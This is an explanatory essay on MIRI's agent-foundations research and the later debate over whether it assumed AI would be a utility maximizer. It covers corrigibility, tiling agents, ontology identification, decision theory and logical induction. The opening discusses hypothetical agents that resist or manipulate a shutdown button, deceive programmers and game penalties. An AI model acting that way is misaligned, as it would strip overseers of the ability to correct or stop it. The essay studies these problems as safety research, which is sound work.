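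The corrected agent also acts as if nobody would press the button, which leads it to gamble strangely. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, heads becomes the only case without a press, so the expected value of W without a press is 10. The correction gives the agent the same 10 after a press, so it builds the arm, as though this could prevent bad luck. Soares and colleagues suspect that a better account of counterfactuals could fix this. They are less hopeful about the neglected upkeep, because that follows from the compensation itself.

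They also considered simpler remedies. One was to make the agent uncertain about its utility function. In their example, an agent tries to maximize people's inner satisfaction and has to learn what produces it. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would still resist programmers who tried to stop it from drugging people. Another was to penalize deception, which they compared to fitting a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread. The agent would still have a reason to look for tricks that the penalty did not cover.

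The maximizer in this paper is a test agent. Soares and colleagues write that they do not expect to attach such buttons to real machines, and that the framework people eventually use for corrigible reasoning will quite likely look nothing like theirs. They also suggest that a solution may require abandoning utility maximization, though they do not know what could replace it.

But the theorems do depend on the agent being a maximizer. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, an explanatory post, describes them as straightforward consequences of expected-utility maximization that need no unusual ideas about agents or shutdown. A system that maximizes nothing might stop when someone presses the button, as simple programs do, and the mathematics gives no reason to think otherwise. Soares and colleagues expected trouble in practice because they thought almost all rational agents would have reason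 to protect their goals, and a footnote in their paper defines rational agents as von Neumann–Morgenstern agents. A system that pursued a goal less consistently might also resist shutdown, but showing this would require a separate argument. The paper's warning about real AI therefore relies on something close to the forecast claim.

### Agents that look for proofs

MIRI's early work on self-improvement was mostly about agents that do not maximize expected utility. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) modelled an AI that can build successors. They called an agent "tiling" if its way of making decisions would lead it to approve building very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

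The basic agent has a goal G, which it either achieves or does not, and a formal theory T, which is a set of axioms and rules of inference. It takes an action only if it can prove in T that the action leads to G. The agent does not calculate expected utility, even though G can be written as a utility function with the values 1 and 0. It would refuse an action with a 99.9% chance of success if it had no proof that the action would succeed, and it has no preference between two actions that provably work.

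Now suppose that this agent, the parent, is deciding whether to build a successor that uses the same theory and the same rule. The reasoning runs into what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named the Löbian obstacle:

1. The parent cannot check the successor's actions one by one, which is the difficulty behind Vingean reflection.
2. The parent therefore has to reason in general terms. It knows that the successor will take an action b only if there is a proof in T that b leads to G.
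3. To approve the successor, the parent has to get from "T proves that b leads to G" to "b leads to G".
4. This step assumes that T's proofs on the subject are reliable. Since the parent accepts only what it can prove in T, it would need a proof in T that T is reliable.
5. Löb's theorem (1955) blocks the proof. If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T already proves φ.
6. T can therefore vouch for its proof of a statement only when it proves the statement anyway. A theory that vouched for all its possible proofs would prove every statement, including the false ones.

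The parent could instead build a successor with a weaker theory whose reliability T can prove. But that successor could approve only a successor with a still weaker theory, so each generation could prove less than the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle, but thought they had only partly solved the underlying puzzle. They also extended the model to probabilities and expected utility, but described the extension as very crude.

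This problem therefore affects agents that maximize nothing, as long as they require proof. It is harder to say whether it affects systems that never prove anything, which include most of the AI that people use. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged in the agenda that the results might look like artifacts of formal logic, but replied that many of the same obstacles also appear in early attempts to combine logic with probability.

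Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, are more hopeful about probability. They cite Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and they sketch tiling results for agents that do maximize expected utility. In their terms, an agent at one moment trusts an agent at another if the first would not prefer to modify the second. Assuming that a policy's results depend only on what the agent does and not on how it thinks, they prove that an agent that chooses its entire policy in one maximization never strictly prefers to modify itself.

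Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because a single calculation decides everything and no agent has to trust another. They prove a similar theorem for an agent that chooses one action at a time, but must assume that its choices already fit together well. They think this assumes too much to explain how an agent could come to trust itself. They also say that tiling theorems are far from yielding practical advice.

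Expected utility went from a crude extension of this line of research in 2013 to its main subject in 2025. The Löbian obstacle did not come from assuming that AI would be a maximizer, and a maximizer that reasons with probabilities may be the easier case.

### Where the diamond is

Ontology identification does involve a utility function, but a very simple one. The problem grew out of a weakness in AIXI, whose reward depends on its inputs. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had used the same setting to define a universal measure of intelligence, which scores agents by how much reward they can obtain across environments. Soares and Fallenstein object that agents with very high scores would probably seize control of their own inputs. They argue that punishing these agents for trying would only encourage them to deceive their programmers until they could no longer lose.

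Avoiding this would require scoring an agent by what happens in the world. For Soares's diamond-making machine, the utility of a possible future is the amount of diamond in it, but the machine first has to find the carbon atoms in its model. An ontology is the set of basic things that a theory assumes to exist. Ontology identification is the task of finding what a goal expressed in one ontology, such as atoms and bonds, corresponds to in a model that uses another. Soares and Fallenstein note that looking for atoms in a program that models atomic physics is very different from looking for them in one that models quantum physics.

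The difficulty remains even if the system doesn't maximize anything. Suppose someone asks a system to keep one particular diamond safe, or only to report whether a sealed box contains a diamond. The system can do neither reliably unless something links the word "diamond" to the right part of its model, and that link doesn't require the system to rank possible futures. The agenda describes a similar difficulty in value learning. If people label training examples in terms of a system's current model of the world, the labels may stop making sense when the model changes. A system with only habits and no model of the world would not face the problem in this form, although it might still apply a word to the wrong things.

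The other part of the agenda's work on world-models, naturalized induction, doesn't require a goal. Ray Solomonoff's ideal predictor considers every computable environment. An embedded agent should consider only environments that contain it. Soares and Fallenstein ask how to define that set and which of those environments count as simple.

### The same payoffs, different counterfactuals

In decision theory the agents usually maximize expected utility, but the research is about a different part of the formula. Consider two copies of one program that play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player either cooperates or defects. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The copies cannot affect each other.

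An agent using standard causal reasoning holds the other player's move fixed. Whatever that move is, defecting is worth 1 more than cooperating, so both copies defect and get 1 each. An agent that recognizes that identical programs must make identical moves would compare 2 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperate. Both agents have the same utilities and choose the action they rate highest, but they disagree about what would happen if they acted differently.

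Soares and Fallenstein think the answer should respect the logical link between the programs, but they say nobody knows how to formalize it. It is unclear whether the link still holds if the other player runs the same algorithm in another programming language, or makes the same choice only 98% of the time.

Self-knowledge causes problems even with one player. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey by MIRI's Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant that first appeared online in 2018, discusses an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and cares only about money. If the agent knows its own program well enough to be certain that it will take the $5, it assigns zero probability to taking the $10. Calculating the expected utility of taking the $10 in the usual way then requires dividing by zero.

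An agent that searches for proofs about its options can make a worse mistake and take $5 when it could take $10. In formal logic, "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true whenever the agent does not take the $10. Let P be the statement that taking the $5 yields $5 and taking the $10 yields $0. If the agent finds a proof of P, it takes the $5, which makes P true. Löb's theorem then implies that P is provable. Given enough time to search, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

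An agent can't be sure that its hardware will work, but this uncertainty doesn't ensure that it will correctly evaluate actions it rarely takes. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always turns left and would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects turning right to go badly because it would then be malfunctioning, whether or not the right-hand path is a good one.

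Updateless decision theory, Wei Dai's proposal, changes a different part of the calculation. Demski and colleagues explain it with a story about Omega, a being that predicts people perfectly and tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 after heads. Once the agent has seen heads, paying looks like a pure loss. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 100 = $45 on average, while a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Dai's first version of the theory picks an action for an observation o as follows:

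π*(o) = argmaxₐ Eₚ(u | π*(o) = a)

The agent takes the action a that has the highest expected utility, under u, as its response to o. It calculates that expectation using the probabilities p it had before it observed anything, which is why it pays Omega.

This research comes closer than the shutdown papers to describing an agent that someone might want to build, because the formula is a rule for choosing well. But the research does not depend on the rule taking that form. The agenda cites work by Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and others on programs that read each other's source code before playing a prisoner's dilemma once. One of their programs cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. Two copies of this program cooperate with each other. A proof that they cooperate would make them cooperate, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists. Opponents cannot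 exploit the program, because it never cooperates without a proof that they will too. It does not calculate expected utilities, and researchers use the payoffs only to judge how well it does.

These puzzles arise for systems that compare options, or that deal with others who can predict them, whether or not those systems have a consistent ranking of all outcomes. A thermostat faces none of these puzzles because it never considers what would happen if it did something else.

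### Probabilities for mathematics

Logical uncertainty is about belief, so a utility function has no obvious place in it. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Hutter and colleagues had proposed an attractive starting distribution, but Will Sawin and Demski had shown that no computer could approximate it.

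MIRI's main result on the subject is *Logical Induction*, which Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016. *Logical Induction* describes a market in mathematical statements, where a share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true. A reasoner sets the price of each share, and that price is its probability for the statement. Over time, a theorem-prover settles more statements and the reasoner adjusts its prices. The traders are all the betting strategies a computer could run reasonably quickly. The reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if none of these traders can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

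Suppose a quick program can detect a pattern in a long series of statements well before the theorem-prover reaches them. If the prices never reflected the pattern, a trader using the program would get richer without limit, so a reasoner that meets the criterion must eventually learn the pattern. If no quick program can find a pattern, as seems to be the case for the digits of pi, the reasoner ends up giving each possible value of a distant digit a probability of about 10%. Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that the criterion can be met by describing an algorithm that meets it, but the algorithm is far too slow to be useful. The guarantees also hold only in the long run and don't specify how soon the reasoner will learn any given pattern.

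The market resembles the money-pump arguments for expected utility, but the dollars only measure how much someone could make by trading against the prices. The reasoner has no goals and takes no actions. The criterion could apply to anything that assigns confidence to claims it has not yet checked, so it does not support the idea that MIRI's mathematics was all about maximizers.

### Doubts about the formalism itself

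From 2018, MIRI researchers increasingly treated the standard model of a rational agent as something that needed replacing. *Embedded Agency* contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. He can hold every possible version of the game in his head and never has to think about himself. Emmy acts in the real world and is part of it. She is smaller than the world, so she cannot store even one complete and accurate hypothesis about it. She is made of the same kind of stuff as everything else, and she can change herself or break.

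AIXI is a model of agents like Alexei. Demski and Garrabrant say they set it up as "a bit of a foil", to show what a theory of Emmy could not assume. Alexei can treat the world as a function from his actions to rewards and look for the action with the highest reward. Emmy has no such function, because her choice is itself a fact about the world she is in. They write that optimization is clearly an important part of agency, but that nobody can say what it is for an embedded agent, even in theory, "without making major type errors". In programming, a type error means giving a procedure the wrong kind of input. Standard Bayesian reasoning has a similar problem, since it starts from a list of complete hypotheses that is supposed to include the truth.

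*Embedded Agency* also takes inspiration from AIXI. Demski and Garrabrant feel they understand how Alexei works, and they want to understand Emmy equally well. They still expect her to pursue goals and search for good actions. They also worry that any search over a rich enough set of possibilities may turn up something that is itself searching, with a different aim. For example, a part of an agent whose only job is to make money might recommend plans that make a lot of money and wreck everything else. This could happen even if the agent's overall preferences did not fit the expected-utility formula.

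Demski went further in a 2020 post, *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, which argues against treating a utility function as a program that computes a number from a complete physical description of a possible world. This view rules out some reasonable preferences. For example, an agent might want somebody to press a certain button eventually, no matter when. No program can compute the utility of a world in which nobody ever presses the button, because no finite stretch of history rules out a later press. Demski preferred an approach from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, in which an agent assigns values directly to events it can think about. The value of an event must be the probability-weighted average of the values of the ways it might happen. An agent could then care about diamonds without first having a complete physics in which to define them.

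As the title suggests, this is a fairly conservative revolt. Demski gave up the function from worlds to numbers and kept the expected values.

In a 2022 series of posts on what he called geometric rationality, Garrabrant rejected independence, one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. A couple who cannot agree on which of two cities to move to may reasonably prefer tossing a coin to choosing either city, because the toss is fair to both partners. But independence implies that a mixture of two options can never be better than both. If city A is at least as good as city B, then mixing each of them half and half with A must leave the order unchanged, so A for certain is at least as good as a toss between A and B. A defender could save the axiom by redescribing the outcomes, so that moving to a city after a fair toss differs from moving there because one partner insisted.

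These posts came years after the agenda, so they cannot show what MIRI thought in 2014, but they do show that people who worked on its problems could drop large parts of the expected-utility framework and continue their work. Not all of them dropped it permanently, since Demski was proving theorems about maximizers again in 2025.

### The problems compared

| Problem | Does a utility function appear? | Whose function is it? | What remains for a system that maximizes nothing? |
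|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | Yes, throughout | A test agent's | The theorems no longer apply. A separate argument would have to show that the system resists shutdown. |
| Tiling agents | Hardly at all in 2013; yes in 2025 | A model agent's; the 2013 agent mostly seeks proof that it will reach a goal | The Löbian obstacle, if the system demands proof |
| Ontology identification | Yes, a very simple one | A test agent's | Nearly everything, if the system has a model of the world and a task in human terms |
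| Naturalized induction | No | Nobody's | Everything, for a system that learns about a world containing it |
| Decision theory | Usually, and researchers hold it fixed | An ideal agent's, which designers might try to approximate | The puzzles about counterfactuals, if the system compares options |
| Logical induction | No | Nobody's | Everything |

The comparison favours the idealization claim. Most of these difficulties arise when an agent reasons about itself, the world it is part of, or mathematics it has not yet worked out, and a utility function is either absent or easy to replace. Corrigibility is the exception, and its importance for real AI depends on how closely real AI resembles a maximizer.

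Decision theory and the tiling agents give the design claim some support. The tiling papers are about an AI's decisions to modify itself, and in 2013 Yudkowsky wanted something close to proof for those decisions. But their contribution to such an AI would have been a way of trusting proofs, and most of the agents in the original paper had no expected utility to maximize.

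## How have defenders described the work since 2018?

People at MIRI have explained the agent-foundations work in several ways since 2018. Most say the aim was understanding, but Yudkowsky has also described the aim as finding something for a finished AI to pursue. Some of the explanations that stress understanding still describe an AI as a search for good actions.

### The comparison with probability theory

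Outsiders often asked why an institute worried about AI spent so much time on decision theory. *Comment on decision theory* (2018) gives an answer that Rob Bensinger, who handled much of MIRI's public communication, had first written on social media the year before. He said that MIRI worked on counterfactuals, coordination and updatelessness (the feature of Wei Dai's theory that makes an agent pay Omega) because these topics are confusing, which to him meant that there were gaps in people's best understanding of good reasoning. He denied that the aim was to make AGI systems "decision-theoretic, whatever that would involve".

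He asks readers to imagine engineers who have no working theory of probability. With enough trial and error, they might still build a machine that reasons well about uncertain things, just as evolution "built" humans without such a theory. But the engineers would be "flying blind". They could not predict which kinds of design were worth trying, or say much in advance about how capable or safe a particular design would be. They also could not trace problems to their causes.

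Bensinger thought that AGI developers who did not understand counterfactual reasoning would be in a similar position, because such reasoning is central to what people mean by AGI. He wanted developers to be able to plan ahead, aim for narrow design targets and avoid opaque, improvised systems, which he considered incompatible with how people build secure software.

On this account, the theory is for the people who build the AI and need not be part of the AI itself. But the account does include a preference about design. A developer who had already settled on a large trained network might use the theory to anticipate problems, but would have given up the transparency that Bensinger hoped the theory would make possible.

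Bensinger also included an explanation from Soares, who says that one can think of the whole AI problem as taking a certain function

f : Q → R

and finding an input that makes its output large. The input is the AI's next action, encoded as a number. The output is how "good" the universe is if the AI takes that action. Soares wants a theory of logical uncertainty because this search means estimating the values of a function that nobody has time to compute exactly. He wants a decision theory because people do not know which function to use, since they cannot say precisely what "if the AI takes that action" means.

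The agent that convinces itself to take $5 instead of $10 is in effect using the wrong function, one that assigns a value of 0 to taking the $10, and searching harder would not help it.

Soares's function looks much like expected utility, since it scores each action by how well things go if the AI takes it. So the post denies any plan to make AI decision-theoretic but also describes the AI problem as something close to maximization. Soares says that implementing an AGI design won't look like decision theory, and he does not say that anyone should program the function into a machine. He compares this to rocket design, which looks very little like discovering that gravity follows an inverse-square law, though engineers will find their job much easier if they know about gravity. This is the idealization claim, but it relies on part of the forecast claim, because the idealization is useful only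 if real AI systems do something like choosing actions for their results.

### Which decision theory would the AI end up with?

Yudkowsky's addition to the same post is harder to reconcile with Bensinger's opening denial. He remarked that "there are multiple fixpoints in decision theory". A fixpoint here is a way of making decisions that an agent would keep if it could rewrite itself. An agent that uses causal decision theory, which treats the other player's move in the prisoner's dilemma as fixed, would see reasons to modify itself. But Yudkowsky thought it would become a strange system he called "Son-of-CDT" rather than adopt functional decision theory. He and Soares had proposed that theory, which tells an agent to choose as though it were settling what every copy of its decision procedure does. Yudkowsky concluded that, as with utility functions, people want some things in an AI that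 it will not necessarily acquire by improving itself.

That is a reason to care which decision theory the finished AI uses. If the AI won't find the right one on its own, somebody has to give it that theory, or at least a starting point that leads to it.

Yudkowsky said more about this on Facebook the same year, in a discussion with Michael Cohen. Cohen agreed with most of MIRI's views but not this one. He was more than 99% confident that an aligned superintelligence would secure a good future even if it used causal decision theory, and he wanted MIRI to put more effort into ontology identification and naturalized induction instead.

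In reply, Yudkowsky used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the second player refuses. Suppose the sum is $10 and the second player will predictably refuse anything less than $9.99. A causal decision theorist treats this refusal as a fact about the world, so it offers $9.99 and keeps a cent. It could try to do better by building a tougher successor. Yudkowsky answered that the second player would predictably refuse the successor's lower offers too, and that the causal decision theorist would not see this as something its own choices could affect.

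Cohen objected that the first superintelligence could prevent any such opponent from existing. He added that it would need this ability anyway for the outcome to count as a success, so a better decision theory would not help it.

Yudkowsky thought developers could plausibly get away with making the first AGI a causal decision theorist if it had a limited task, was not superintelligent in every domain, thought only about things fairly close to it in space and time, and could not freely modify itself. But they would need to understand the better decision theory to know that these restrictions were necessary. He compared two programmers who both choose mergesort, a simple sorting algorithm. One understands the more complicated quicksort and chooses mergesort because it is easier to debug, while the other chooses it because it is the best algorithm they think they can grasp. Yudkowsky would trust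 the first programmer much more.

He was therefore defending research on an ideal agent while accepting that the first AGI might use a theory he considered wrong. His position supports the idealization claim for that first machine. But he did care what a later, more ambitious machine would contain, because he thought causal decision theory was unsuitable for projects such as coherent extrapolated volition.

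Bensinger was more relaxed about what the AI would contain. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, he wrote that correct reasoning could arise in an AGI "incidentally or implicitly", as long as the system was safe and nothing hid the properties that mattered for alignment. He said he did not want decision theorists to try to build AI systems, "even notional ones". Others on the forum saw the subject as partly about design. One participant complained that academic philosophers were less interested in how to write down a decision theory that would lead to good outcomes if someone created an agent that used it.

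### Shah's doubts

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who worked on machine learning, replied to Bensinger's post that the rationale made sense to him and agreed with his own model. He found it plausible that people would need this kind of understanding to align systems much more powerful than humans, and also plausible that they would not. But he did not plan to work on decision theory, partly because he was better suited to machine learning and partly because he doubted that the research would help much with the first powerful AI systems. He thought those systems might not look like the good reasoners MIRI studied and might arrive before anyone had solved the problems.

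Shah expected those first systems to be only somewhat more powerful than humans. He thought people could make them safe by aligning machine learning techniques directly, then use the systems to help solve agent foundations before building anything much stronger. He suspected this was his main disagreement with people at MIRI. The agenda would also have left some problems to early AI systems, but not the problems in agent foundations.

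The commenter gsastry asked what it would mean for the research to "not apply" to a system, since decision theory seemed to be a way of understanding AI systems in general. Shah replied that he was fairly confident that updateless decision theory and logical induction had little to do with understanding AlphaGo or OpenAI Five, OpenAI's system for playing the video game Dota 2. He was less confident that agent-foundations results would have little to do with understanding the first powerful AI.

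Daniel Filan accepted the claim about existing systems, but replied that game theory, probability theory and causal decision theory have a lot to do with understanding how to build programs like these. He thought the disagreement should be about whether research on embedded agency could succeed as well as those older theories had, and then have as much influence. He also disliked what he took to be Shah's implication that advanced AI won't use updateless decision theory because AlphaGo doesn't.

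Shah agreed that such a success would prove his second claim wrong, but if powerful AI was close, he would be surprised to see the success come in time. He also explained why he concentrated on the case where theory comes late. If nobody can build powerful AI without agent foundations, delaying the research does little harm because it delays powerful AI too. The worrying case is that people can build powerful AI without the theory and this leads to catastrophe.

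Bensinger's analogy is weakest in that case. It shows how a theory helps engineers who have it before they commit to a design. In Shah's scenario, developers already have a working system built without the theory, and agent foundations would have to explain that system afterward.

gsastry agreed with both of Shah's claims, perhaps less confidently, and suggested two intuitions that might explain MIRI's position. One was that an ideal reasoner might be to AI what a Carnot engine is to real engines. The other was that an agent is less capable if people can "money-pump" it, which means leading it through trades that each look good to it and leave it worse off overall. More advanced agents should therefore behave more like ideal ones.

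Shah was unsure that any such ideal reasoner exists. Even if one does, he thought people were unlikely to identify it, understand it deeply enough and use it to improve machine learning before someone built powerful AI by other means.

He accepted much of the argument about money pumps, including that advanced AI should be harder to exploit in this way and that some utility function was more likely to describe its behaviour. But he saw no reason why the function should be simple, or why the AI should work by calculating the expected utility of every action and picking the highest. His example was a function that counts the paperclips in the last state of the universe. He would be very surprised if anyone built a powerful AI by hard-coding that function and designing the system to maximize it. He would be even more surprised if a powerful AI acted according to that function whenever someone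 asked it in English to make paperclips.

Shah accepted a weak form of the forecast claim and expected the design claim to be false of whatever people built. He objected to Bensinger mostly on timing and relevance, and did not accuse MIRI of designing a paperclip maximizer.

### What the puzzles were supposed to reveal

When another commenter under the post asked what was still unsolved, a well-informed participant's answer included a coordination problem that makes Bensinger's talk of "holes" more concrete. Two players who reason about each other can each imagine the same game with less and less time to think, and learn from these smaller games. A single game then becomes rather like a repeated one. Repeated play makes it possible for selfish players to cooperate, but it also makes many bad arrangements stable.

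In the commenter's example, each player suspects that the other is following this strategy: cooperate 1% of the time as long as the other player follows the same strategy, and otherwise always defect. With the payoffs used earlier for the prisoner's dilemma, the other player's cooperation is worth 2, and defecting oneself is worth 1. If both follow the strategy, each can therefore expect

0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.01

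A player who abandons the strategy is certain to face defection and gets at most 1. Both players therefore have a reason to continue, although each would get 2 if both always cooperated. The commenter knew of ways to avoid such traps, but these either required everyone to have access to an idealized device or left players open to exploitation.

According to the same answer, MIRI's best theories did not fit together. Updateless decision theory needs beliefs that are fixed at the start and already include everything the agent might learn. A logical inductor starts out very ignorant, and its beliefs gain structure as well as detail, so its earliest beliefs would be a poor basis for all of an agent's choices. Separately, functional decision theory needed an account of cause and effect between logical facts, which nobody had.

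These examples support Bensinger's claim that the subject was confused, but they don't show whether AI developers needed to resolve the confusion. Another commenter argued that developers didn't need to. In this commenter's view, people find decision theory useful because they know little about their own decision-making and the world mostly doesn't react to the details of how they decide. When other agents do react to those details, as in the puzzles MIRI liked, the commenter thought one should study the whole interaction mathematically and stop talking about decisions. The commenter also argued that someone designing a program can reason about the program directly.

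This objection goes further than Shah's, because it implies that the ideal agent is not the right thing to study even with plenty of time. But accepting it may mean giving up less than it appears, since anyone who analyses the interaction between two programs still has to say which outcome is good and which program to write. MIRI's results on programs that read each other's source code were already roughly this kind of analysis.

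### Rockets and deconfusion

In October 2018, Yudkowsky made the case for MIRI's research in a fictional dialogue, *The Rocket Alignment Problem*. It is set in a world where people have airplanes but have not worked out Newton's physics. Beth works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, which shares MIRI's initials. She worries that a rocket pointed at the Moon and launched will not arrive there. Alfonso, a sceptic, cannot see why her institute spends its time on abstract questions.

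One question the institute studies is how fast you would have to fire a cannonball for it to keep circling a perfectly spherical Earth with no atmosphere. Nobody in the story plans to travel this way, but Beth argues that people who can't answer the question in such a simple case don't yet understand how anything moves through space, so they can't plot a course to the Moon. She says that everyone is confused about trajectories and that her colleagues are trying to become less confused.

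In the dialogue, Beth has no list of components to work through, and she doesn't claim that solving the cannonball problem would be a step in assembling a rocket. This answers a misunderstanding, since Bensinger's analogy could leave readers thinking that MIRI was working through a list of components for a safe AI. Soares had similarly written on the Effective Altruism Forum that MIRI expected work on its problems to help "in a gestalt way" with many different kinds of failure. For instance, a better grasp of counterfactual reasoning would help people understand the first AGI systems in general, which would make people more likely to be able to deal with deception or unstable goals. One LessWrong reader complained that explanations like this were buried in comment threads. Until Yudkowsky's post, this reader had pictured research only as direct work on a problem.

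Readers of Yudkowsky's story can easily believe that cannonballs are relevant to rockets, because they know that the same laws govern both. They don't know whether the same is true of ideal agents and trained networks, so the analogy explains MIRI's hopes without showing that those hopes were well founded.

In November 2018, Soares named the aim "deconfusion", by which he meant, roughly, making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity. At ten, he was confused about how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and he says the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused as well. By twenty he was no longer confused, although he was no better a mathematician than they had been, because later mathematicians had found coherent concepts that he could learn.

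The word "deconfusion" implies little about AI design. Georg Cantor's work on infinite sets, for example, succeeded without anyone building a machine. Researchers could likewise become less confused about agency and conclude that people should build something with no overall goal, or build nothing.

Soares thought that current concepts of "optimization" and "aiming" were too imprecise for people to direct a powerful AI safely, and he admitted that he might talk nonsense if he tried to explain them himself. He also thought that people could build AGI without clearing up this confusion, since evolution had produced intelligence without understanding it. But evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, and humans went on to use birth control. Soares worried that engineers who relied on huge amounts of gradient descent would likewise get systems that pursued something other than what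 the engineers had trained them for.

Soares was therefore worried about trained systems whose aims nobody had written, and he did not assume that programmers would write a utility function for the AI to follow. Still, his deconfusion work began with a view about what powerful AI would be like. He expected highly capable systems to be optimizers of some kind, and he wanted people to be able to aim the first ones at chosen tasks. An optimizer in this loose sense does not have to satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

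### A target for the finished system

Yudkowsky later gave a different description in a tweet. He said the idea of agent foundations was "finding a coherent target to try to get into the system by any means", and that the means could include deep learning. He guessed that nobody had yet managed to communicate this idea. The tweet is quoted in a LessWrong discussion that seems to be from 2023, so he probably wrote it that year or earlier.

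A target is part of the specification of a finished AI. If MIRI had fully resolved its confusion and found that no coherent target was possible, the research would have succeeded as deconfusion but failed at what the tweet describes. In that respect, the tweet is closer to the design claim than anything in Bensinger's post or Soares's definition.

In the tweet, Yudkowsky separates what the AI would pursue from how people would build it. An engineer could take a target that theorists had worked out and try to train a neural network to pursue it, without programming an expected-utility calculation. How much the target would resemble a utility function depends on what Yudkowsky meant by "coherent". MIRI's researchers often used the word for preferences that fit the expected-utility formula, but it can also just mean that the target makes sense. The person who quoted the tweet was not sure, but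 thought, partly because of a 2016 talk, that Yudkowsky meant a target concerning the world outside the computer.

That person had raised the subject by guessing that much of MIRI's research simplified the problem by supposing that people already knew how to give an AI real-world objectives as a utility function. Little of it, the person thought, seemed to suppose instead that people were extremely good at gradient descent. Another participant replied that MIRI had not assumed anyone could simply hand an AI a utility function, and pointed out that people from MIRI had written most of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper about trained systems that develop objectives of their own. The same participant conceded that work on changing ontologies and on low-impact agents assumed people could get some information into an agent's values, and that much other material made the stronger assumption.

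This division fairly describes the mathematics. People who wanted to know what to put in place of the utility function in the shutdown paper would have found a coherent target useful, but that does little to explain why MIRI worked on probabilities for mathematical statements.

MIRI's explanation of the name "agent foundations" suggests that the agenda was not aimed at building such an agent soon. A post written on the institute's behalf said that "agency foundations" might have been a better name, because people almost certainly don't want their first AGI systems to be agents in every sense. The idea was to understand planning, self-modelling and optimization without building an open-ended optimizer, at least "until you've gotten a lot of practice" with more limited systems. That qualification leaves open the possibility that somebody should eventually build one.

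Other defences have focused more on the quality of the research than on its purpose. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee who stressed that he was speaking for himself, called the Agent Foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said it had produced a great deal of good research. He also credited MIRI with correct predictions about deception and unintended drives in AI systems. If he is right, those predictions are evidence that MIRI forecasts well, but it could have made them without its mathematical work.

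### Were these explanations new?

Some critics suspect that defenders describe the past too favorably. One complained on LessWrong that alignment theorists use words like "deconfusion" to protect their ideas from falsification. Another, who had joined these discussions in 2019, agreed and said that people had since forgotten or "deliberately minimized post-hoc" some assumptions from that time, which made the field's record look better than it was.

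The name "deconfusion" for MIRI's aim was new, but the reasoning was not. Bensinger's analogy closely follows the agenda's argument that people without probability theory would struggle even to ask an AI for the right kind of help. In 2012, two years before the agenda, Yudkowsky had written that he distrusted any proposal to have an AI answer a philosophical question that its programmers could not answer. He said such questions are hard because "we don't know what procedure will output the right answer", and more computing power does not fix that. He compared such proposals to claiming that a program would solve the problem of free will after a thousand years of processor time.

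Bensinger overstated the case when he wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the main reason for the work had "never been" a fear that people would build the wrong decision theory into an AI. That may well be true of his own reasons and the official ones, but another LessWrong user reports that Wei Dai remembers the early concern as something like needing to solve decision theory fully before anyone built AGI, because the AI might otherwise give in to threats or fail to cooperate with other AIs. This second-hand report of an old memory is weak evidence alone, but it agrees with Yudkowsky's remark in Bensinger's own post that an AI would not necessarily find the right decision theory for itself.

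The "coherent target" also has precedents in the early documents. In 2013 Yudkowsky wanted a meta-utility function that somebody would code explicitly, and the agenda set out to specify which goals would be good for an AI to have. His indifference to the means is harder to find there. The agenda did consider systems that learn values from labelled examples, so having programmers write out a utility function by hand was never the only route. But MIRI said it preferred precisely specified algorithms that people could inspect, and in November 2018 Soares was still looking for an alternative to gradient descent. Yudkowsky may always have been willing to use deep learning if nothing better turned up, but his tweet makes the method sound much less important to MIRI than it was.

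## Can research on ideal agents help without being a design for one?

Bensinger's comparison with probability theory and Yudkowsky's story about rockets both assume that people can use a theory of ideal agents without building an ideal agent. Whether that is true depends on what they want the theory for. Rice and Manheim's *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (2022) sorts the case for HRAD into four arguments, previously scattered across papers, forum threads and private conversations. It finds that supporters sometimes used more than one of these arguments or left it unclear which one they meant.

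### Four arguments for the same research

The most modest argument, incidental utility, is that HRAD has some value for AI safety, though not necessarily more than other research. Rice and Manheim's example is Wei Dai, who thought decision theory could help people understand how AI systems with flawed decision procedures might fail. This is useful only if future AI makes decisions in a way that can go wrong as the theory describes, but it doesn't require anyone to build anything from the theory. Wei Dai also objected that such research might speed up AI capabilities more than safety, which he gave as a reason he had stopped working on decision theory.

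The bolder deconfusion argument is that people have no hope of aligning smarter-than-human AI while they are this confused about agency and reasoning. For this argument to hold, future AI has to be the kind of thing those concepts describe, but nobody has to build an agent from the theory or even finish the theory. Rice and Manheim quote Demski, who wrote in 2018 that he did not think there was a true rationality "out there in the world", or a true decision theory. He worked on agent foundations because he was still confused even after accepting that.

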